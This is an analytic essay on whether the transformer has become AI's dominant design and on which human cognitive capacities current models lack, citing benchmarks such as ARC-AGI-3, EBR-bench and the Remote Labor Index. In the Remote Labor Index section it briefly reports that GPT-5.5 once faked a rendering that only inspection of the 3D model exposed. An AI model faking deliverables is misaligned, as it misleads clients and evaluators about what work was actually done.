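The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model, released in June 2025, but went back to full attention in every layer for M2 that October. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, recalls that the company's small hybrid models had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at problems that require several linked steps of reasoning. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but could not be sure that the tests would still predict real performance in an even bigger model, or that the hybrid had no other weaknesses.

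Sun also describes practical obstacles to linear attention. It was more sensitive to rounding errors, and its software was immature. A new architecture also has to support reusing calculations when many requests begin with the same text, because this saves companies a great deal. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives test results for sliding windows rather than linear attention. On a RULER task of picking out common words from a 128,000-token text, the full-attention version scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72.

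MiniMax moved away from full attention again in June 2026, this time with a different method. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is used in the company's M3 model. A small scoring network divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, and ordinary attention then covers only those 2,048 tokens. The model still stores every key and value, so a passage skipped at one step remains available at the next. In a 109-billion-weight test model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the method matched grouped-query attention on benchmarks and used 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a length of one million tokens. The scoring network still processes every earlier token, so a small part of the computation still grows with the square of the length.

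Linear and sparse attention are compatible, and laboratories have begun to combine them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps the linear layers but replaces the other 24 with DeepSeek's version of sparse attention, which covers at most 2,048 positions for each query. K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model, and none of its layers attends to the whole text. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also combines the two methods, with 34 of Moonshot's linear layers and 11 attention layers of DeepSeek's type. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* calls it a "super hybrid".

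Full attention in every layer is no longer the usual choice either. Of the 101 models in Raschka's list, at least 57 replace or restrict full attention in some or all layers. Of these, 21 are hybrids with linear-attention or state-space layers, and most of the rest alternate full attention with sliding-window attention, as Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss do.

### Writing out of order

All of these models still write one token at a time, while text diffusion models fill in many at once. To train a diffusion model, the developer blanks out random tokens in real text and has the network restore them. To write an answer, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds. It might produce a 2,000-token answer in 64 rounds, where an ordinary model would take 2,000 steps. Raschka had bookmarked 39 papers on such models by late 2025, but found that the largest and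 most capable open-weight models still wrote from left to right.

Diffusion changes what the network learns to predict, whereas linear attention can be used with next-token prediction. But a laboratory could switch to diffusion and keep its transformer. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, uses the architecture of Llama 3 and removes only the mask that blocks information from later tokens. Projects that train on video or on an agent's own experience may depart from both the transformer and next-token prediction.

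The training objective of ordinary models has changed only a little. DeepSeek V3 learned to predict one token beyond the next, and Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, learned to predict three beyond it, which can also speed up its text generation.

### Training recipes and agent software

Laboratories run the post-training stages in a similar order, but the content of those stages increasingly sets their models apart. Nanbeige 4.1 improved on its predecessor mostly through reinforcement learning and training on example answers. Moonshot trained K3 as an agent in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can safely run programs. The losses in the Olmo experiment also suggest that a recipe developed for one architecture may not transfer to another without more work, so a laboratory cannot count on changing the two separately.

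Agents add another layer, the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. When Moonshot tested K3 against rivals, it used three harnesses, its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and different models often ran in different ones. Models and harnesses are not freely interchangeable. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if a harness fails to return all of K3's earlier reasoning to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session. A buyer comparing two agents is therefore often comparing two combinations of model and harness.

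### What outsiders know about the closed models

The most capable models are closed. As AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains, customers can reach GPT-5 or Claude only over the internet, and the weights never leave the provider's servers. The companies have published little about how these models work. OpenAI described GPT-4 as transformer-based in 2023 but withheld further details of its architecture, including its size. Google called Gemini 2.5 a mixture-of-experts transformer in 2025. Both companies have also released smaller open-weight transformers, but their best products may use a different design. Anthropic has no model in Raschka's list and names no architecture in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

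Raschka classes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers, which is probably right, but the type of attention they use is not publicly known. Lambert put the chance that one of the three leading closed models uses recurrent layers at about 50%, but called this "a total guess".

Performance gives some indirect evidence. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, by Raschka's measurements, open-weight models typically match closed models released two to six months earlier. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. If closed laboratories had a fundamentally better architecture, one might expect a wider gap. But different designs can reach similar scores, and a closed laboratory could use a better design to cut its costs.

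This uncertainty matters more when dominance is measured by revenue than by number of models or volume of text. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports usage and revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, so their designs are largely public. But closed providers, which keep their designs mostly secret, took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

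### "Structured ferment"

Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School thinks it is too early to say whether the transformer will prove to be AI's dominant design or one branch among several. In an essay that the investment firm Marcellus quotes, he says AI is in a period of "structured ferment", in which many companies are still entering and the shakeout has not come. But he suspects that some companies are already building up computing power, customers and experience that others will find hard to match.

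Most of this is compatible with Raschka's comparisons, because Lakhani does not deny that today's models are transformers. The claim is about whether models will remain transformers, which current market share cannot settle. The number of new companies is also not evidence against a dominant design, as the hard disk industry showed.

Lakhani compares AI to the car industry of 1926, when hundreds of firms sold competing designs. By then the petrol engine had long since won, but the V-8 had yet to become dominant, so whether the industry had settled on a design depended on which part of the car was being considered. AI in 2026 looks similar, in that nearly all developers use the transformer's basic structure but are still redesigning its attention layer.

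Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem ask mainly about the business model, which hardly depends on the architecture. *New business standards in the age of AI*, from the University of Stuttgart institute where two of them work, describes technology, services and business models as developing together. Their prediction that companies would sell AI as a service has held up well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all charge for access over the internet.

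Someone who thinks the transformer is here to stay and someone who shares Lakhani's doubts can agree about every model that exists today, but they should still give different odds that a model without attention will lead the field in 2030.

### Verdicts, level by level

Deep learning is a dominant design by any of the tests. Every model in these comparisons is a deep neural network, including the recurrent and diffusion models, and no rival approach has a comparable place in the market for general-purpose AI.

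The transformer block also passes, though less certainly, because the result depends on what counts as a transformer. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with some state-space parts, but Nvidia's earlier Nemotron hybrids as state-space models with some transformer parts. Even if none of the 21 hybrids counted, 79 of the 101 models would still be transformers, far above Anderson and Tushman's 50 per cent. The basic block has also lasted well beyond their four years, and models with no attention remain marginal. Mixture of experts is now normal in large open-weight models, but it became widespread only in 2025, so it has not yet lasted the required four years.

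Attention has no dominant design within the block. Full attention in every layer used to be dominant, but it is no longer the majority choice. Most of the new versions are meant to make attention more efficient, as one would expect once the core design is settled, but the variety of methods looks more like the period of ferment before a design becomes dominant.

There is also some evidence of lock-in to conventional attention, although it seems weak. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly because it could reuse existing hardware and software. Lambert found that poor software made the Olmo hybrid more expensive to train with reinforcement learning than the ordinary transformer, but he expected repairs to take three to six months, which is too short a delay to lock in an industry. Switching may also be getting easier, since an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's work optimising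 the low-level code that runs on its chips.

Next-token prediction is the dominant training objective for language models, and diffusion is a niche alternative. The sequence of post-training stages is a strong candidate for a dominant design, but the version with long written reasoning is too recent to pass the four-year test, and laboratories use different tasks and rewards. The current recipe as a whole is therefore a provisional dominant design among open-weight models, and probably among closed ones.

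Agent software does not have a dominant design. Companies sell similar-looking products, but no standard yet lets a customer replace the model or the harness without affecting the other.

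## Which human cognitive capacities current systems are said to lack

An industry can agree on a design that never does what its investors hope for. Critics of the present recipe expect it to fall short of human-level intelligence. Their case usually comes down to four premises:

1. Humans have certain basic cognitive capacities.
2. Current AI systems lack them.
3. More scaling, meaning more computing power, data and model size, will not supply them.
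4. Human-level general intelligence requires them.

If all four premises are true, reaching human-level general intelligence will require a different approach. The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, while premise 1 mostly supports premise 4 by showing that the capacities are possible and that people rely on them. The argument needs only one capacity for which all the premises hold. For example, if AI systems lacked only lasting memory, scaling could never provide it, and general intelligence required it, the conclusion would follow however good the systems were at everything else.

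Researchers can test the first two premises now by giving people and models the same tasks. The debate is mostly about five capacities: continual learning, sample efficiency, core knowledge of objects and agents, causal models of the physical world, and transfer to unfamiliar problems.

### An uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both did well on the abilities that depend most on knowledge, and their most serious gap was in storing long-term memories. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last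 Bottlenecks* lists other abilities on which the two models lost many points, including visual processing, working memory and speed.

The project's website still showed only these two models in August 2026, so the totals are several model generations out of date. A total can also mislead, because a model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory would score 90 per cent but retain nothing from one conversation to the next. If premise 4 is true of memory, that score would overstate how close the model is to general intelligence.

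### Continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. People do it all the time, but they can lose this ability while keeping many others. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could still hold a conversation and reason, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. A language model with frozen weights is in a similar position, although it can keep notes.

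Epoch AI, a research group, uses the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers to test how far notes can make up for frozen weights. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times, and only the last two games count. Each game has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model can write notes, and whenever its transcript grows too long, typically past 250,000 tokens, the software replaces it with a summary.

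Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results and found no improvement in three leading models over up to 30 games. The models handled "fatigue" badly. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player making random moves takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and after 30 games they were still making the same mistakes. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

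This changed within months. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. Epoch then banned the card, though the best human player had used it too. A high score does not prove that a model learned anything by playing, so Epoch also compares a model's results with and without eight practice games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Thirteen people completed the same exercise, but Epoch measured their improvement from their first two games to their last two, so their gains are not directly comparable with the models'.

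Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch, thought it understated what models could learn. The models' notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes and uncorrected contradictions, and the auditors wanted the software to make the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability. The disagreement is about the difference between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does in a particular test). Epoch's choice makes sense for an employer who wants to know how a model will behave when left alone, but a low score can't show that the model is unable to learn.

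Notes also leave the weights unchanged. A developer can put new facts into the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, but the model may not learn from them as a person would. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and models the same made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The lessons covered only neighbours in the ranking, always named in the same order. For example, a learner might have to mark "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Einstein is better than Kennedy" as true or false. The test covered every pair in both orders, including "Einstein is worse than Lincoln" and "Lincoln is better than Kennedy".

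The fine-tuned models, which had 67 to 70 billion weights, got every taught item right but did no better than chance when the names came in the opposite order. Over the whole test, they scored 79 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 73 per cent when it put Presley first. People scored 90 and 86 per cent, respectively. People also learned faster, passing 90 per cent on the taught items after about ten repetitions, compared with 35 for fine-tuning.

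When the models had the lessons in their context window instead, they needed only two repetitions and did better on the test, though still worse than people. But when Han and McClelland gave one of them the ranking as a single line, it answered almost perfectly. Many of the people had worked out that ranking without being told to, and these people did better than those who had memorised separate facts. The models didn't summarise what they had learned in this way, though they could use such a summary when given one.

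The comparison somewhat favors people. Han and McClelland excluded 18 of their 72 participants for failing to learn the lessons well enough. The models date from 2023 and 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length. A current reasoning model would very likely write down the ranking unprompted, but that would help only with information in its context window. The leading products still don't update their weights during use, so this deficit remains, although models have become better at using notes to work around it.

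### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, compared the amounts of language that children and models receive. A child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Where adults talk little to children, the figure may be a tenth of that. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, trained on about a trillion tokens, between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand times as much.

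The gap has since widened. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens come to about 11.6 trillion words, which is 190,000 times the higher estimate for a five-year-old and 1.9 million times the lower one. Frank describes the output of models trained on human amounts of text as incoherent at best and says they cannot learn a new task from examples in the input, while a child who has heard relatively little language can still learn a new board game at school.

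One objection to counting only words is that evolution did part of a child's training in advance. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game and versions of it that disguised objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. Players took under two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the most heavily disguised version. Much of their speed in the original came from prior assumptions, but the experiment can't separate those they inherited from those they had learned since birth.

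The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks evolution explains little of the gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. He suspects that evolution found good learning rules and goals, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. This is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with something like a pre-trained network, but a small amount of inherited information can still be a large head start. For example, a tendency to divide the world into solid, lasting objects would take up little of the genome and could greatly reduce the experience a child needs.

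Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that the optic nerves carry roughly ten million bits per second. At that rate, a twelve-year-old would have received some 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over about 200 million waking seconds. A text of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴. By this measure the child has had more data than the model, though one second of vision is usually much like the next. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. That is strong evidence that no single sense provides the missing data, but they still touch things, move around and interact with other people.

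Frank also gives interaction as a possible explanation. Adults simplify what they say to a child and respond to what the child says, whereas a model in pre-training receives text that isn't tailored to it and cannot ask questions.

Driving is the most quoted comparison. California requires learners under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, about 130,000 times as far, and its software also trains on billions of simulated miles. But the teenager has been learning about moving objects for 16 years. If all of those roughly 93,000 waking hours count as practice, Waymo's cars have spent only about 70 times as long on the road, assuming the same speed. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its driver-assistance software, which would take about 3,600 times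 as long as the teenager's waking hours.

Even these smaller ratios are rough. Waymo's mileage includes ordinary taxi trips, and the company did not need all of them to teach its cars to drive. The software also has to run on a computer that fits in a car, and the public expects it to be much safer than a 17-year-old driver. The comparison shows that nobody has yet built a system that could learn to drive in 50 hours after general training, but it does not show that software needs 130,000 times as much experience as a person.

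Patel's argument about post-training is stronger. By then, pre-training on trillions of tokens has given the model whatever head start it can, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. An educated adult doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. Evolution and early childhood cannot account for this difference. Economics may explain some of it, since a company that sells the result to millions of users can afford wasteful training. Poor sample efficiency in training is still the best-supported of the five deficits.

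### Core knowledge of objects and agents

Core knowledge is the basic understanding of objects, actions, number, space and social relations that children have very early in life. Babies, for example, come to expect that a hidden object still exists. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, cite evidence that these abilities appear even in remote cultures and that specialised brain networks support them. Psychologists disagree about whether the abilities are innate or learned early. In either case, children have them before they have much language, so language cannot be their source.

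Luo and colleagues use this to explain two odd facts about language models. First, models can fail at tasks that people find trivial, such as counting a few items, while solving advanced mathematics problems. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Second, models' answers can get much worse when a minor detail of the question changes. Luo and colleagues suggest that both happen because models learn complex abilities from text without the simple ones that children build them on, which makes the models' skills fragile.

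Their main evidence is a set of tasks adapted from child psychology, covering 12 abilities. In the three-mountain task, for example, a child says what a miniature landscape looks like from somebody else's position. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven, but failed badly at working out how a scene looks to another person, which children can do at about three.

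This evidence is weaker than it looks. The tasks used pictures and video, so a model that has the concept being tested might still fail because it processes images poorly. Luo and colleagues also admit that a machine could reach robust intelligence by another route, in which case it would not matter that it learns things in a different order from a child. They don't think the architecture rules out core knowledge, and they propose using artificial training data to supply it. They therefore accept premise 2 without concluding that AI needs a new architecture.

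*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. The games assume only core knowledge, so facts learned from text should help little. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

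A system without a usable notion of an object could hardly have done this, so the best models' deficit with objects is much smaller than GPT-4o's. The games reveal less about whether models understand agents. Some include guards and patrols that move by fixed rules, but a player can win without considering what a guard sees or believes. Whether models robustly understand other minds is still disputed, and settling it would take tests like the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Frank recommends because it aims to test infants and machines on the same questions.

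### Causal models of the physical world

A world model predicts how an environment changes, and a causal one also predicts what would happen if someone intervened. Cocks crow before sunrise, so crowing can be used to predict dawn, but only a causal model implies that silencing the cock will not delay the sunrise. Young children seem to learn causes by experiment. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which children form hypotheses about how something works and then test them.

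GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules, using a shorthand it had invented to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. The purpose of a causal model is to predict the effects of one's actions and then correct those predictions.

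Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The medians exclude people who didn't finish the level, so the comparison favours humans if anything. The result also bears on sample efficiency, because it shows that a model that needed vastly more training data than a person can need less experience than a person to learn a new game.

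But in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is always a definite goal, whereas real objects slip, bend and break. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, compared with 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model's skill extends to robot tasks on which the company never explicitly trained it. A company video shows the model controlling real robots as they unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube.

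Patel, however, notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. He was writing in June, before Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score. The newer evidence is a simulation and a demonstration by the model's maker, and a robot can also do well by reacting skilfully without predicting much. Models can clearly learn the causal rules of small artificial worlds, but how well they understand the physical world is still disputed.

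### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

Transfer is using what one has learned to solve new kinds of problems. ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence that humans can do this, since ARC Prize did not select participants for experience with puzzles, and people could solve every game without instructions. The best models' scores rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in a few months, but two complications make this less clear evidence of transfer in AI.

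The score depends heavily on the harness that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games in two harnesses. The standard one, which is the same for every company's models, carries over only what the model writes in its visible notes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories automatically. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

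OpenAI had complained about this in the summer, when GPT-5.6 officially scored 7.78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company beat Opus 5's score by changing two settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that software built for the test is off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. That seems right, since human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. It also means that some of the failure in earlier scores came from how the test handled memory rather than from an inability to solve unfamiliar problems.

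The scores are also hard to interpret because a company can train a model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't tell how many it used. Results from smaller models give some reason to suspect that practice raises scores. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that were also meant to be unfamiliar, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 per cent and 2.82 per cent. What these models learned to solve the first kind of puzzle did not carry over to the second. The leading models may have a more general skill, or their developers may have prepared them for more kinds of puzzle. ARC Prize sees meaningful progress in generalisation but does not regard Astra as AGI.

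The Remote Labor Index is a less artificial test because it gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

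Better models explain only part of the rise between October 2025 and mid-2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an improved setup, with up to 24 hours of computing per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the first one's work. Judges also need to check the work carefully, because GPT-5.5 once faked a rendering and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell. On the other hand, the index compares one model with specialists in many fields, and no single freelancer could do well in all those fields.

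A freelance project has no fixed set of moves and no level to complete, so the agent has to judge for itself whether a client would accept the work. That may be why scores on the index have stayed well below those on ARC-AGI-3, though both have risen fast. The deficit has shrunk a lot on closed problems with clear feedback, but less on open-ended work.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 1 is broadly true, but critics often compare models with people at their best. A quarter of Han and McClelland's participants failed to learn four facts about chess players well enough to stay in the study, and people in Dubey's experiment struggled when their usual assumptions no longer held.

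Premise 2 was a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2024 but is now too broad. Current systems still lack lasting learning in the weights and sample efficiency during training, but the leading models can now understand simple objects and work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world. For other minds, real-world physics and open-ended work, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models are less reliable than people, not that they lack the capacity. The argument is strongest if it rests on continual learning and sample efficiency, but a critic would still have to show that scaling can't supply them and that general intelligence requires them.

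## Whether more scaling could supply what is missing

The claim that scaling won't lead to human-level AI can mean two things. One is that a laboratory that only scales up the present recipe will never get there. The other is that the recipe will fail even with modifications, such as a routine that updates a model's weights as the model works. Many people who believe the first claim reject the second, and only the second, if true, would force a company to abandon most of what it has built.

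### Copying a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects human-level AI to work more like the brain than like a language model, argues that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitation. He gives two clear examples of systems that learn continually: the deep Q-network (2013), which learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each has a procedure for choosing the next move and a rule for permanently changing its weights to improve later moves. Both can go from random weights to expert play without examples to imitate, and Byrnes thinks the human brain is the same general kind of learner.

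His argument then runs as follows:

1. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and improves at the game Breakout over a million rounds of training.
2. A transformer sees the whole history and learns to predict each next move, much as a language model learns to predict text.
3. The developer freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by producing the moves it predicts.
4. The transformer may well imitate a player of a given skill. To imitate the improvement, it would have to work out how each round of practice changes the other network's weights.
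5. Its own weights are fixed, so it would have to do this in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input.
6. The only practical way to find out what millions of weight updates produce is to carry them out. A developer who does that is running the second learning algorithm, not imitating it.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could reproduce the deep Q-network's behavior. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually find the network itself. Training a transformer searches only among transformers, so it can find only the one that comes closest to imitating the network.

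Byrnes gives the example of a person called "Joe". A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines sealing the geniuses in with a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy. To judge whether frozen language models could do the same, he considers giving a model, in its context window, a huge textbook on a science unlike anything in its training data. He is sure the model could not understand, criticise and extend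 that science, so a longer window would not be enough. He thinks future models might keep up with the humans if the experiment lasted one minute instead of a century.

The first part of this argument is about how the algorithms work, but the textbook example is a prediction. The prediction could be wrong even if a transformer can never reproduce a million updates of another network, because a model might understand a new science without learning it the way a person does.

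### Learning in the context window

One reply is that in-context learning already does some of the work of weight updates. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed how attention can imitate gradient descent. Suppose a model has to predict a number *y* from a list of numbers *x*, and its input contains *n* solved examples. A separate small model, with weights *w* that start at zero, could learn from those examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η would give it the weights

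w = η (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

and its prediction for a new *x* would be

w·x = η [y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)]

An attention layer without the softmax can compute the second line directly. Each example's *x* is a key, its *y* is the value, and the new *x* is the query. The transformer's weights don't change, but its answer is the same as if it had trained the small model.

Byrnes accepts and cites this result, but only for a small number of steps. If each layer performs one step, a network with 61 layers can perform at most 61 steps in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass for every token, but Byrnes says that even 10,000 passes would not change his argument. His claim is too strong in principle, since a transformer with unlimited room to write intermediate results could carry out any computation. But doing so would be impractical here. Writing out a million updates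 to a network of just a million weights, at one token per changed weight, would take a trillion tokens, or a million times Kimi K3's context window.

Others conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, a general method of updating beliefs on evidence, and so should be able to learn almost anything. Byrnes answers that Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses available to it, and he thinks a truly new science lies far outside those a frozen transformer can represent. Laskin and colleagues reported some direct evidence against him in 2022. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents improving at simple tasks, and reported that it then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes doesn't take that paper at face value, and after reading others like it he concluded that the idea doesn't really work. Even if it does, the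 tasks were tiny compared with a scientific career.

### Databases and Doc-to-LoRA

A second reply is that a model can store what it learns outside its weights. If a user mentions a favourite colour, an agent can save it in a database and look it up a year later. With enough storage, the database could hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes doesn't mind people calling this continual learning, but he distinguishes information from knowledge, which he defines as new ways of thinking. In his view, a 15-year-old with excellent notes is no substitute for the 35-year-old expert they would become, because a mind can use a concept fluently only after internalising it through practice.

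The results from Earthborne Rangers partly support both sides. Notes helped the leading models complete a few more objectives over eight practice games, so external memory can improve skill as well as recall. But a gain over eight games may not extend to what a person learns in 20 years in a profession.

The third reply is to put the context into the weights. Doc-to-LoRA, a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a large table of weights, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

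W_new = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has only eight columns and *A* only eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Developers normally find *A* and *B* through many steps of gradient descent. Sakana instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces *A* and *B* in one step. The main model can then use the document's contents without keeping the document in its context window.

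Byrnes called these ideas cool but does not count them as real continual learning. He wants a learner that can keep building on its own earlier discoveries, as AlphaZero does, but indefinitely. Doc-to-LoRA instead installs the contents of a text that somebody has already written. But it does remove the fifth step of his argument, because the model's effective weights are no longer fixed.

A more ambitious method would have the model solve a problem slowly in its context window, train on its own successful reasoning, and repeat. Byrnes agrees that this would be a real continual learning algorithm, because the code keeps changing the weights. But he doesn't expect it to work, because he thinks a closed system of language models cannot invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights, though he leaves the question open. Such a system would have to select good training examples from the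 record of its own work and avoid overwriting old skills as it learned new ones (catastrophic forgetting). Some researchers who share his low opinion of in-context learning now lean towards the view that occasional fine-tuning of this kind will be enough.

### How far premise 3 holds

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He does believe they can't scale that far, but for other reasons. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) states that no amount of reinforcement learning, image data or extra software will take language models to superintelligence, but adds that he won't defend the claim there and could be wrong.

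For continual learning, premise 3 is true of scaling alone, almost by definition, because a frozen network ten times as large is still frozen. The premise is unproven for modified versions of the present recipe. A company that added a working update routine to its transformer would have changed the recipe, but could keep its chips, its data and most of its software.

Scaling does improve sample efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models needed fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Changes in architecture help too, as when the Olmo hybrid matched its predecessor with 35 per cent fewer tokens. But Kimi K2 trained on at least 190,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and closing that gap would take about 28 successive savings of 35 per cent. Neither scaling nor small modifications look likely to close it soon, so it matters whether anyone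 needs it closed.

### Getting the same result by other means

Many defenders of the present recipe accept that models learn differently from people but deny that this matters. They argue that a model trained on the textbooks of every field rarely has to learn a new field on the job. It can make up for weak intuition by trying thousands of approaches, and for poor memory by searching its files. If AGI means matching humans across nearly all cognitive work, only the quality of the work counts, and premise 4 is false whenever such a substitute is good enough.

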